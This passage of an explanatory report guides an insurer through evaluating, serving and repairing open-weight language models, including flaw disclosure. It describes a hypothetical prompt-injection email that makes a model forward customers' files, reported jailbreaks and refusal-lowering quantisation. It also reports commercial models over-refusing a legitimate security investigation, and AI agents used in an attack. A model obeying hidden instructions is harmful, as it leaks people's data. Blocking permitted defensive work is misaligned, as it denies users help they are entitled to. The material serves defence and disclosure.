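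This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between the three, but it doesn't show what the medical training achieved, because the models also differ in size. MedGemma has 27 billion weights, while the others have 120 billion and 235 billion. To isolate the effect of the training, a tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with the model it started from. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) made this comparison on the task of labelling changes between radiology reports, and the medical models did not outperform their base models.

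Other results are mixed. In *CLINIC* (2025), a test of how trustworthy models are in healthcare across several languages, commercial models such as GPT did far better than medical ones. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), MedGemma came close to much larger commercial models at answering questions using health records. Specialised training helps most when it resembles the job, and "medical" or "insurance" covers many jobs. The insurer should include a good general model in its test even if a specialised one is available.

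### Grading the answers

A simple program can check whether the model found the right policy number. For summaries, the insurer needs people or a second language model to apply the rubric. A model grader can mark thousands of answers overnight, but IMDA warns that it may mark inconsistently and give longer answers higher marks. Both guides recommend checking model graders against human experts on a representative sample.

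Suppose experts grade 200 summaries without seeing the model grader's marks, and find 180 correct and 20 wrong. The model grader accepts all 180 correct summaries, but also 12 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the experts on 94% of the summaries but misses 60% of the errors. The insurer should therefore look at missed errors and false alarms separately. It should also check how often two experts agree, because the grader can't be expected to settle questions on which experts disagree.

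The expert sample can also correct the grader's overall score. In the example, the grader gave 96% where the experts gave 90%, so its score was 6 points too high. If it then gives 97% on 2,000 further summaries, the corrected estimate is 91%. This correction is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 summaries. The margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 points if the insurer had used only the 200 expert grades. A grader that misses most errors therefore adds little precision, however many summaries it marks. The insurer can improve the grader's instructions or try another model as the grader, then repeat the check on new summaries.

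### How precise is a score?

Even perfect grading leaves sampling error, because a different set of letters would have given a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% correct on 400 cases, this is 2.9 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy on letters of this kind is probably between 87% and 93%. To halve the margin, the insurer would need four times as many cases.

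IMDA suggests at least 30–50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. A score of 90% on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a bad model but not to choose between two good ones.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on diagnosis using patient records from ten Chinese hospitals. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each got 30 of 47 right, or 64%. The margin of error on each score is about 14 points, so one model could still be substantially more accurate than the other. The study also used models from early 2025 and translated the records into English, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would handle the original records.

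The insurer can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same letters and looking only at those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 87% on the same 400 letters. If each model had been tested on a different set of 400 letters, the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be 4.4 points. But if A alone was right on 22 of the shared letters and B alone on 10, the margin of error falls to 2.8 points, and A's lead is probably real.

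A model can also score well overall but poorly on one type of case. A model with 360 correct summaries out of 400 might get 331 of 360 typed letters right (92%) but only 29 of 40 handwritten ones (73%). With so few handwritten letters, the margin of error on the second figure is 14 points, so the insurer should collect more before drawing conclusions. It should choose the important subgroups in advance, such as language, type of claim and scan quality, because if it searches through fifty subgroups afterwards, some will look bad by chance. It should also make sure that each subgroup has enough cases.

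### When refusals make a model unfit

A model can know the right answer and still be useless because it refuses to give it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after attackers broke into the company in July 2026, its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers' AI agents. They first tried commercial models through online services, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

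The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work and reports that OpenAI later identified its own models as the attackers.

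For Hugging Face, the weaker model that answered was more useful than stronger ones that didn't, and capability scores would not have predicted this. On ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on software, CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 38.1% and GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%. But CAISI ran that test with the vendor's filters switched off, while ordinary customers have them on.

Hugging Face has not published a check of how accurate GLM-5.2's analysis was, and it has an interest in the success of open-weight models. Its account is good evidence that refusals can stop legitimate work, but weaker evidence of how well GLM-5.2 performed. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

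In other fields, an adopter may want more refusals. Yang and colleagues asked models to write convincing false medical claims and tried simple jailbreaks when they refused. DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied in 49 of 50 cases, and the reasoning version of GPT-4o in 35. Both results should worry a hospital that lets patients chat with a model.

The insurer's letters describe assaults, suicides, drug use and arson, so its test set should include them. The insurer should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses 10% of letters and gets 95% of the rest right, it handles only 85.5% correctly. An open refusal is fairly easy to deal with, because the handler can see it and read the letter. Leaving an assault out of a summary is more dangerous, because nobody will know it is missing.

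### Setting a pass mark and trying the model in live work

As with the attack tests, the insurer sets the pass mark in advance, and IMDA advises documenting the reason for any later change. The insurer might require that the confidence interval for the model's score lie entirely above 85% and that the model make serious errors no more often than the insurer's handlers do. A score of 90% on 400 letters would meet the first condition, since the interval starts at about 87%.

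Some errors are serious enough for what IMDA calls a "hard gate", where a single failure means the model does not pass. The insurer might prepare 60 letters that mention a court deadline and require the model to report every one. Even if it did, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, by the rule of three, so the insurer would be wise to keep a separate search for court dates.

A model that passes is ready for a trial. At first it can summarise each day's letters in the background while the handlers carry on as before. Experts compare a sample of its summaries with the handlers' notes. The model's mistakes do no harm at this stage, and the comparison quickly reveals kinds of letter that the test set lacked.

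Next, a small group of handlers uses the summaries alongside the full letters. The insurer must measure the handler and the model together, because the model's score alone doesn't show how accurate they will be as a pair. In Bahaaeldin and colleagues' study, the first-year resident's score rose from 19% to 65% with help from GPT-5-Thinking, but the model alone had scored 76%. The resident had already done the same 100 requests once, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

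The insurer should record how long each claim takes, how often handlers correct a summary and how many errors they miss. Few corrections could mean that the summaries are good or that the handlers have stopped reading the letters. An expert can find out which by checking a random sample of accepted summaries against the original letters.

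## Does the same model perform equally well wherever it runs?

The insurer's test results describe one installation of a model, with a specific weight precision, serving program and settings. If the insurer moves the model to a cloud host or another serving program, the model's scores may change even though the weights are the same.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the serving program affects a model's scores. They ran five open-weight models in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference. They kept the weights, precision, prompts and hardware the same, and always selected the most probable token. The program often made little difference. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, for example, Qwen3 4B's scores stayed within 0.4 points of each other. But a DeepSeek model with 7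 billion weights scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama.

### How identical weights give different answers

The chat template inserts special markers to show where each part of the prompt begins, and models are trained on an exact format. Ollama added an extra start marker to the DeepSeek model's prompts, and removing it raised the GSM8K score by 7.4 points.

A missing marker can do more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a test of 4,000 requests. With vLLM, the model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's own service. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. This happened because vLLM, as a security measure, passed on only the settings that the model's code explicitly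 declared.

Tool calls can also fail after the model has written them correctly, or nearly so. The model writes each call as text, which a parser in the serving software must recognise. vLLM's parser discarded an entire call if the model labelled it "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 others still failed, some because the model called tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra component that blocks the tokens for any other tool, so part of the model's reliability there came from software that was not in the download.

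Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. The software gives a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token scores 1 higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the software chooses only among the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability.

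Developers recommend values for these settings, but serving programs have their own defaults. At the time of the study, Ollama's defaults included a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. The penalty can reduce repetitive prose, but a calculation often has to repeat numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.7 points, so the penalty and the extra marker appear to explain most of its deficit in Ollama.

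A host's length limits also affect performance. If a host allows fewer output tokens than a model needs for its reasoning, the answer breaks off. If the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) is too small, part of a long claim file never reaches the model.

Even with identical settings, small numerical differences remain. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the software adds from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Serving programs use different orders to gain speed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one the software picks, and everything after that token may then differ. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.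 Turning off one of them, which reuses earlier calculations, changed the DeepSeek model's result in Ollama by seven questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond.

### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

CAISI had to rule out such faults before publishing the GLM-5.2 scores discussed in the previous section. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using Z.ai's online service or any other host. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

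CAISI ran the 8-bit (FP8) version of the model instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve FP8 to its users. It also used Z.ai's recommended temperature, top-p, context length, output limit, system prompt and reasoning settings. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This is good evidence that the model was reasoning properly and that 8-bit precision had not noticeably harmed it. However, neither test requires tools or long documents, so the matching scores don't rule out a faulty tool-call parser.

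For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, and CAISI doesn't explain why. The prompt may help the model reason, or it may only make the final answer easier for the grading software to find. An adopter that left out the prompt could waste time looking for a fault in its servers.

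### Differences between hosts

An adopter that rents access to a model usually can't inspect the host's settings. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses an early comparison of gpt-oss-120b across hosts by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company ran the 2025 AIME 32 times on each host's model. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

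A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium instead of high. Microsoft fixed this within days, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%. Customers who had requested high effort would have had no obvious sign that they were getting medium.

After users complained about Kimi's tool calls, Moonshot AI began checking hosts with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures schema accuracy, which is the share of tool calls in the required format, and whether the model calls tools at the right times. The second measure is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall R is the share of Moonshot's calls that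 the host also made.

In November 2025, schema accuracy for the September version of Kimi K2 ranged from 72% to 100% across hosts. All of Groq's calls had the right format, but its F1 score was only 69.5%. A perfect F1 score isn't realistic because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% when compared with itself, so Moonshot set the pass mark for hosts at 80%.

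Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traces many of the complaints about low scores to wrong sampling settings. It now enforces the correct settings on its own service, helps the developers of vLLM and SGLang fix errors, and gives hosts early access to new models for testing.

Large differences between hosts persisted in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host with a reference deployment, in which the company runs the official weights itself according to the developer's instructions. The index gives equal weight to tool calls, hard academic questions and long documents, and a score of 100% means the host matches the reference. At first, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it. But some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, while the reference scored 37%, and the GLM-5.2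 hosts with the tightest output limits got half the reference score or less on the academic questions.

By November, ten of the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored at least 97% of the reference, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The lowest were Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Price did not reliably predict the score, since CoreWeave was the cheapest host per task and scored 100%.

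Advertised precision doesn't reliably predict performance either. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, Nebius and DeepInfra both list their versions as 4-bit, but Nebius's scored 100% of the reference and DeepInfra's scored 73%.

Some comparisons mix wrong answers with failed requests. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst, in tests by the research group Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer. An overloaded host could score badly even if its model worked perfectly. Both problems matter to the insurer, but it could fix a failed request by sending it again later. Epoch AI also found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a reason to wait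 a few weeks before adopting a new release through a host.

### What quantisation costs

Most studies find that 8-bit versions lose very little performance. Results for 4-bit versions depend much more on the model, the task and the rounding method.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on long documents and long answers. The two 8-bit quantization methods lowered scores by less than 1 percentage point on average, while the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The method with the largest drop, BNB-nf4, is the default 4-bit method in some widely used software. When Llama 3.1 70B had to find facts in very long texts in 26 languages, BNB-nf4 lowered its accuracy by 59 points. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, lost no accuracy on the same test.

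Losses also tended to grow with text length and to be larger in languages other than English. A single claims letter is far shorter than the texts of 64,000 tokens or more in this study, but the file on a disputed claim with years of correspondence might not be. These models date from 2024, so current ones may not have the same weaknesses.

Two studies in medicine found that quantisation caused little loss in performance. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports negligible losses at 8 and 4 bits on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, although quantised models took longer to respond. *Medmarks* (2026) tested two versions of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and found a small but consistent penalty at 4 bits on most of its medical datasets.

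*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) found larger losses in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but some of these are hard to interpret. Quantising BioMistral-7B to 4 bits cut its score on one set of medical exam questions by 19.7%, from 21.3% to 17.1%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model already below that had little measurable knowledge to lose. Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 49.4% to 38.0% on open-ended health conversations looks more serious, but each version of the model graded its own answers, so quantisation may have changed the grading too.

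Their safety results are a clearer warning. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests than at full precision, although it lost less accuracy on the exam questions than most of the other models. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier research in which quantised models became unsafe while a standard measure of text quality stayed good, and some weaknesses appeared only after 4-bit quantisation. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression sometimes makes a model refuse more instead, which would be a nuisance for an insurer whose letters describe assaults and arson.

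If the insurer has enough memory, it should therefore start with an 8-bit version and use a 4-bit conversion only after testing it. This doesn't apply to models such as gpt-oss, whose developer released most of the weights only in a 4-bit format, so the 4-bit version is the original.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a new installation, the insurer should check that it works as well as the developer intended. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for gpt-oss, which starts with a quick test of tool calls. No request may be invalid, and the model must score above 90% on both pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. Pass^k is much stricter. With five independent attempts per task, a model would need to succeed on about 98% of attempts to reach 90% on pass^k.

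The next step is to reproduce a published score, using the developer's prompt and settings. Developers' own GPQA scores are a reasonable target, since Epoch AI found that most agree closely with independent results. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. In Epoch AI's tests, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, and the differences could have been due to chance. A test this small can reveal a broken template but not a two-point drop. The insurer should add a test with long answers, since Moonshot uses one to catch quantisation problems that short tests miss. If the score is too low, the team should first look for empty or cut-off answers and check the template and sampling settings.

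The insurer then runs its own letters through both the installation and a reference deployment, and compares the results. For the reference, it can rent machines for a day and run the official weights exactly as the developer recommends. It should run the reference twice to learn how often the same set-up gives different results. The letters should include long files, every language the insurer handles and subjects that might trigger a refusal. The team should also repeat its attack tests, because Pape and colleagues found that one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between serving programs.

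Suppose the insurer will accept a loss of at most 3 points. On 400 letters, only the reference is right on 14 and only the new installation is right on 8, so the new installation is 1.5 points worse. The margin of error is 2.3 points, so the true loss could be as high as 3.8. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the installation still hasn't passed. If the same proportions held for 1,600 letters, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points and the loss would be at most about 2.6, which is within the insurer's limit. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* treats a host as matching the reference if the confidence interval includes 100%. With too few test cases, even a poor installation could meet that standard.

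The insurer should repeat the acceptance test whenever it changes the host, hardware or software, including after a security upgrade. It should also record the hardware, template and all settings in its inventory so that it can trace a change in results. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so the insurer might run a short test every night and the full one only after a change.

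The nightly test matters most with a cloud host, which can change its software without telling customers. It can be as simple as sending the same 50 invented letters and recording the score, the number of failed requests and the length of the answers. A sudden drop in length is a warning sign. In Artificial Analysis' first results, the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference.

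## How are flaws in the model itself reported and fixed?

Suppose the insurer's attack tests find an email layout that makes its model forward other customers' files in 12 of 200 attempts. Other adopters of the model probably have the same weakness, so the insurer wants to warn them and the developer as well as protect itself. If the flaw were in vLLM, the maintainers would publish an advisory with a CVE number and a fixed version. Developers and security teams have not yet agreed on a similar process for flaws in a model's learned behaviour.

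### CVE numbers for model behaviour

CVE numbers are assigned by numbering authorities, many of which are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An authority may not decide whether to assign a number based solely on a product's use of AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists. The insurer's problem could qualify because a successful attack exposes confidential files.

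Deciding what the number would refer to is harder. Under the rules, authorities should treat problems as separate if someone could fix each one independently. A programmer can correct one faulty line in vLLM and leave another. But the weights that make the model follow the fraudster's hidden instruction also make it follow the claims handler's instructions, and retraining might stop the model from following instructions hidden in this layout but not in a similar one. The insurer therefore can't tell whether it has found a whole flaw or one example of a much larger one.

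The security company Zafran points out that the usual classification assumes a clear cause, reproducible steps, a list of affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. The insurer can't easily supply any of these. The attack works 6% of the time, so a developer who tries it ten times has a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of never seeing it succeed. A useful report therefore has to give the number of attempts, the settings and the exact copy of the model. The affected versions might include hundreds of fine-tuned and quantised copies from different publishers.

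NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models should be assigned to the frameworks and applications that use them. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the flaw is in the application that let the query through. On this view, the insurer's mistake was to connect a model that reads strangers' emails to a tool that can open every customer's file. NVIDIA adds that a CVE is useful only if the problem is specific to one model, because a warning that applies to all models doesn't help anyone fix theirs.

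The first part of this argument is convincing, since changing the application is usually the quickest repair. The second part is weaker because success rates in the public hijacking competition differed widely between models, so a warning that one model is unusually easy to hijack would help adopters choose. NVIDIA also publishes models itself and has an interest in keeping CVEs off them. The company makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, because people can identify and discard such a file. The CVE rules also allow a CVE number for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious.

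Practice mostly follows NVIDIA's view. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the numbering system, a draft guide on AI from one of its working groups emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Under a policy from November 2025, OpenAI does not assign CVEs to jailbreaks or hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). It generally does assign them to flaws in software that it distributes, including flaws that users must fix themselves. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss, and users would have to replace their own copies to fix a weakness to jailbreaks, but the policy would still exclude that weakness.

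A similar flaw in an application can get a number. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency team, records a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab involving prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. The entry lists the exact versions affected, for example from 17.8 until 17.8.2, so an administrator can see whether to update. The insurer's claims application is unlikely to get such an entry, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the flaw is in the application, other insurers that built similar applications around the same model may never hear of it.

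### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it had been developing with other companies. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, lists the scale's four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating modelled on CVSS.

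Anthropic's criteria mainly measure how useful a jailbreak is to someone who wants to misuse the model. The insurer's hijacking email would probably score low on the first criterion, because forwarding a file takes no special ability, yet it could cause a serious data breach. Resilient Cyber similarly notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It doubts that most organisations will adjust the scores to their own circumstances, since few did so with CVSS. It favours merging such efforts with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws that its author helped to found at the security non-profit OWASP.

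### Where to report a flaw

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that took a position, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17% reports of hallucinations. The insurer's hijacking report would therefore be more likely to be accepted than a report that users can persuade the model to give abusive answers.

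*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Meta and Google, which publish the open-weight models Llama and Gemma, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google instead refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, which a self-hosted copy of Gemma doesn't have. NVIDIA accepts reports of security vulnerabilities in any of its products by form or email. Before it needs to report a flaw, the insurer should check its model developer's policy, including whether it covers downloaded models or only the online service.

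A report sent through a developer's own channel may also get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used the reporting address of the company now called SpaceXAI to email it a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. Some bounty programmes require participants to keep their findings secret even after the developer has fixed the flaw, so an adopter whose open-weight model has the same weakness would get no warning.

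Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard, notify every affected developer at once, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for shared reporting infrastructure and legal protection for researchers.

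A working demonstration, FLARE-AI, followed in July 2026. It is an open-source form with six required questions, and it can prepare one report for several developers, coordinators and databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that it delivers reports to only a few organisations so far, though users can download a report and send it to others themselves. One of the organisations that receives reports directly is CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University says can issue CVE numbers and public notes when a report warrants them.

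CERT/CC has published a note on two jailbreak techniques, one of which worked on services from eight companies, including DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. CERT/CC rates the techniques as low in severity on their own. The note lists vendors and services rather than model versions, so an adopter running DeepSeek's weights would have to try the techniques itself. The note also shows that unrelated models can have the same weakness, which makes a list of affected products hard to complete.

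Delaying publication until a fix is ready works less well for open-weight models than for commercial services. The vendor of a commercial service can fix the flaw for every user before the details are published, but many copies of an open-weight model will still be vulnerable whenever the researcher publishes. The researcher can reduce the harm by first publishing which tools or permissions to switch off, and giving the exact wording of the attack only to the developer and to adopters who can show that they need it for testing.

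The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reserves the usual advance notice for serious, clearly defined flaws with a feasible technical fix. Such flaws include jailbreaks that work very broadly. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

### What an adopter can follow today

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems. Six of them accept reports about any AI system, including a self-hosted one, and allow public disclosure:

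| Service | Reports it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for AI flaws | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, with some limits | 9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, another incident database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | No |
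| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | No |

The insurer can follow CERT/CC's notes, the developer's announcements and the model's page on Hugging Face, where other users often report problems first. It can check AVID and the incident databases every month or so. Incident databases mainly record past harm, so they are more useful for thinking of new tests than for early warning.

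None of this replaces the scanners that match software with CVE entries. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only a model's name, or leave further details to a free-text box. An entry about "Qwen" may not show whether the insurer's 4-bit, fine-tuned copy has the problem. Someone has to read the entry, turn it into a test and run it. That person needs time set aside for this, since no automatic alert will prompt them.

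### Choosing a fix

The insurer can act before anyone answers its report. The table lists its options from quickest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for an organisation with its own engineers.

| Fix | Time needed | Main cost | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tools or permissions | Minutes to hours | Staff do more by hand | Tasks that need the tool |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes, with a fallback ready | Lost automation | Everything that depends on the model |
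| Add or improve a guardrail | Hours for a simple rule, days or weeks for a trained filter | Delay and computing on every request | Legitimate requests that look suspicious |
| Edit the weights | Hours, plus testing | Specialist skill | Behaviour related to the edit |
| Fine-tune | Days to weeks | Examples, computing and new tests | Other skills and existing safety training |
| Install a new release | Weeks or months, if one comes | A full round of testing | Any part of the model's behaviour |

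**Fewer tools or permissions.** The insurer's application can let the model open only the file of the customer whose email it is handling. Ordinary program code enforces this limit, so if the code is correct, no wording in an email can get around it. Engineers can check it like any other access control, without estimating an attack success rate. Resilient Cyber argues that AI agents need firm limits like this because guardrails work only some of the time.

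The limit means that handlers must do the work the model no longer can. If 3% of 2,000 daily emails each need two minutes of a handler's time, that adds two hours of work a day. The limit also doesn't prevent all of the harm, since a hijacked model could still write a false summary that persuades a handler to send the file.

**Withdrawal.** If the model has already leaked files, or its access can't be limited quickly, the team should switch it off. The handlers then read the letters themselves, or the application uses an earlier version that the insurer has kept with its settings. The earlier version may have the same flaw or older ones, so the team should rerun the saved attacks on it first. Switching the model off for practice once or twice a year would show whether the handlers can manage without it.

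**Guardrails.** The insurer could start with a simple rule that stops any outgoing message containing another customer's claim number. It could then train a filter to recognise emails that give instructions to the model.

The best evidence of how well a repaired guardrail can work comes from a commercial model. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to make it identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended the model and announced its return on 30 June. By then, it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI confirmed the result, according to Resilient Cyber.

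That figure applies to the reported technique and not to new ones. Resilient Cyber also describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Guardrails still differ in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers reliably jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. All four are commercial models, and the insurer can't assume a filter it trains itself will match the best of them.

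Stricter filters also block more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious. When a writer for Resilient Cyber used the model to look up research on jailbreaks, this triggered the filter and he was switched to an older model. If the insurer's filter wrongly stops 1% of 2,000 daily emails, handlers have 20 more to read each day. That may be acceptable for an insurer but not for an emergency service.

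To fine-tune the model, the team collects examples of the attack, writes the response the model should have given, and trains the model to make that response more likely. The team doesn't have to train every weight. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. The team can leave these fixed, train two smaller matrices (4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096), and add their product to the original. This reduces the count to about 131,000 trained numbers, or 0.8% as many.

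In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse and colleagues note that skilled developers who want to remove a model's safeguards can carry out such training on a single machine, but that the largest models need far more computing power and expertise. An insurer that wants to strengthen those safeguards has the same requirements, so it can repair a small model much more easily than a very large one.

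If all the training examples are attacks, the model may learn to distrust every email that asks for a document. The team should include honest requests with similar wording and keep some attack layouts out of the training set for testing. It also has to repeat the tests of refusals and summaries, since fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken safety training. The insurer should replace a model with a suspected backdoor, because fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor.

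**Editing the weights.** Instead of training on many examples, an engineer can calculate a direct change to the weights. Suppose a weight matrix W receives a list of numbers k when the unwanted behaviour occurs, and the engineer wants it to produce v instead. The engineer can replace W with

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

which turns k into exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk)(kᵀx) / (kᵀk). Inputs that have nothing in common with k stay as they were, but inputs that resemble it change too. To the model, an honest customer's request to forward a document may look very similar to the fraudster's.

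This method works best for a narrow correction, such as updating an outdated fact. A general weakness to hidden instructions doesn't correspond to one input k, so the engineer would have to find a pattern that many attacks share. Copying refusal-related weights back from the original model, as described earlier, is a broader fix of this kind, but only for refusals.

Edits may not last either. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, a group of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. Those researchers were trying to break the repair, but because the examples were unrelated, the insurer's next round of training on old claims might also bring back a behaviour it had removed. The insurer should therefore test the repair again after every later change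 to the weights.

Developers have the original training data, large amounts of computing power and specialists in safety training, so when they prepare a new release they can attempt repairs that an adopter can't. One option is to filter harmful material from the data before training. Tse and colleagues consider this among the most durable defences, because later training cannot reactivate a skill that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

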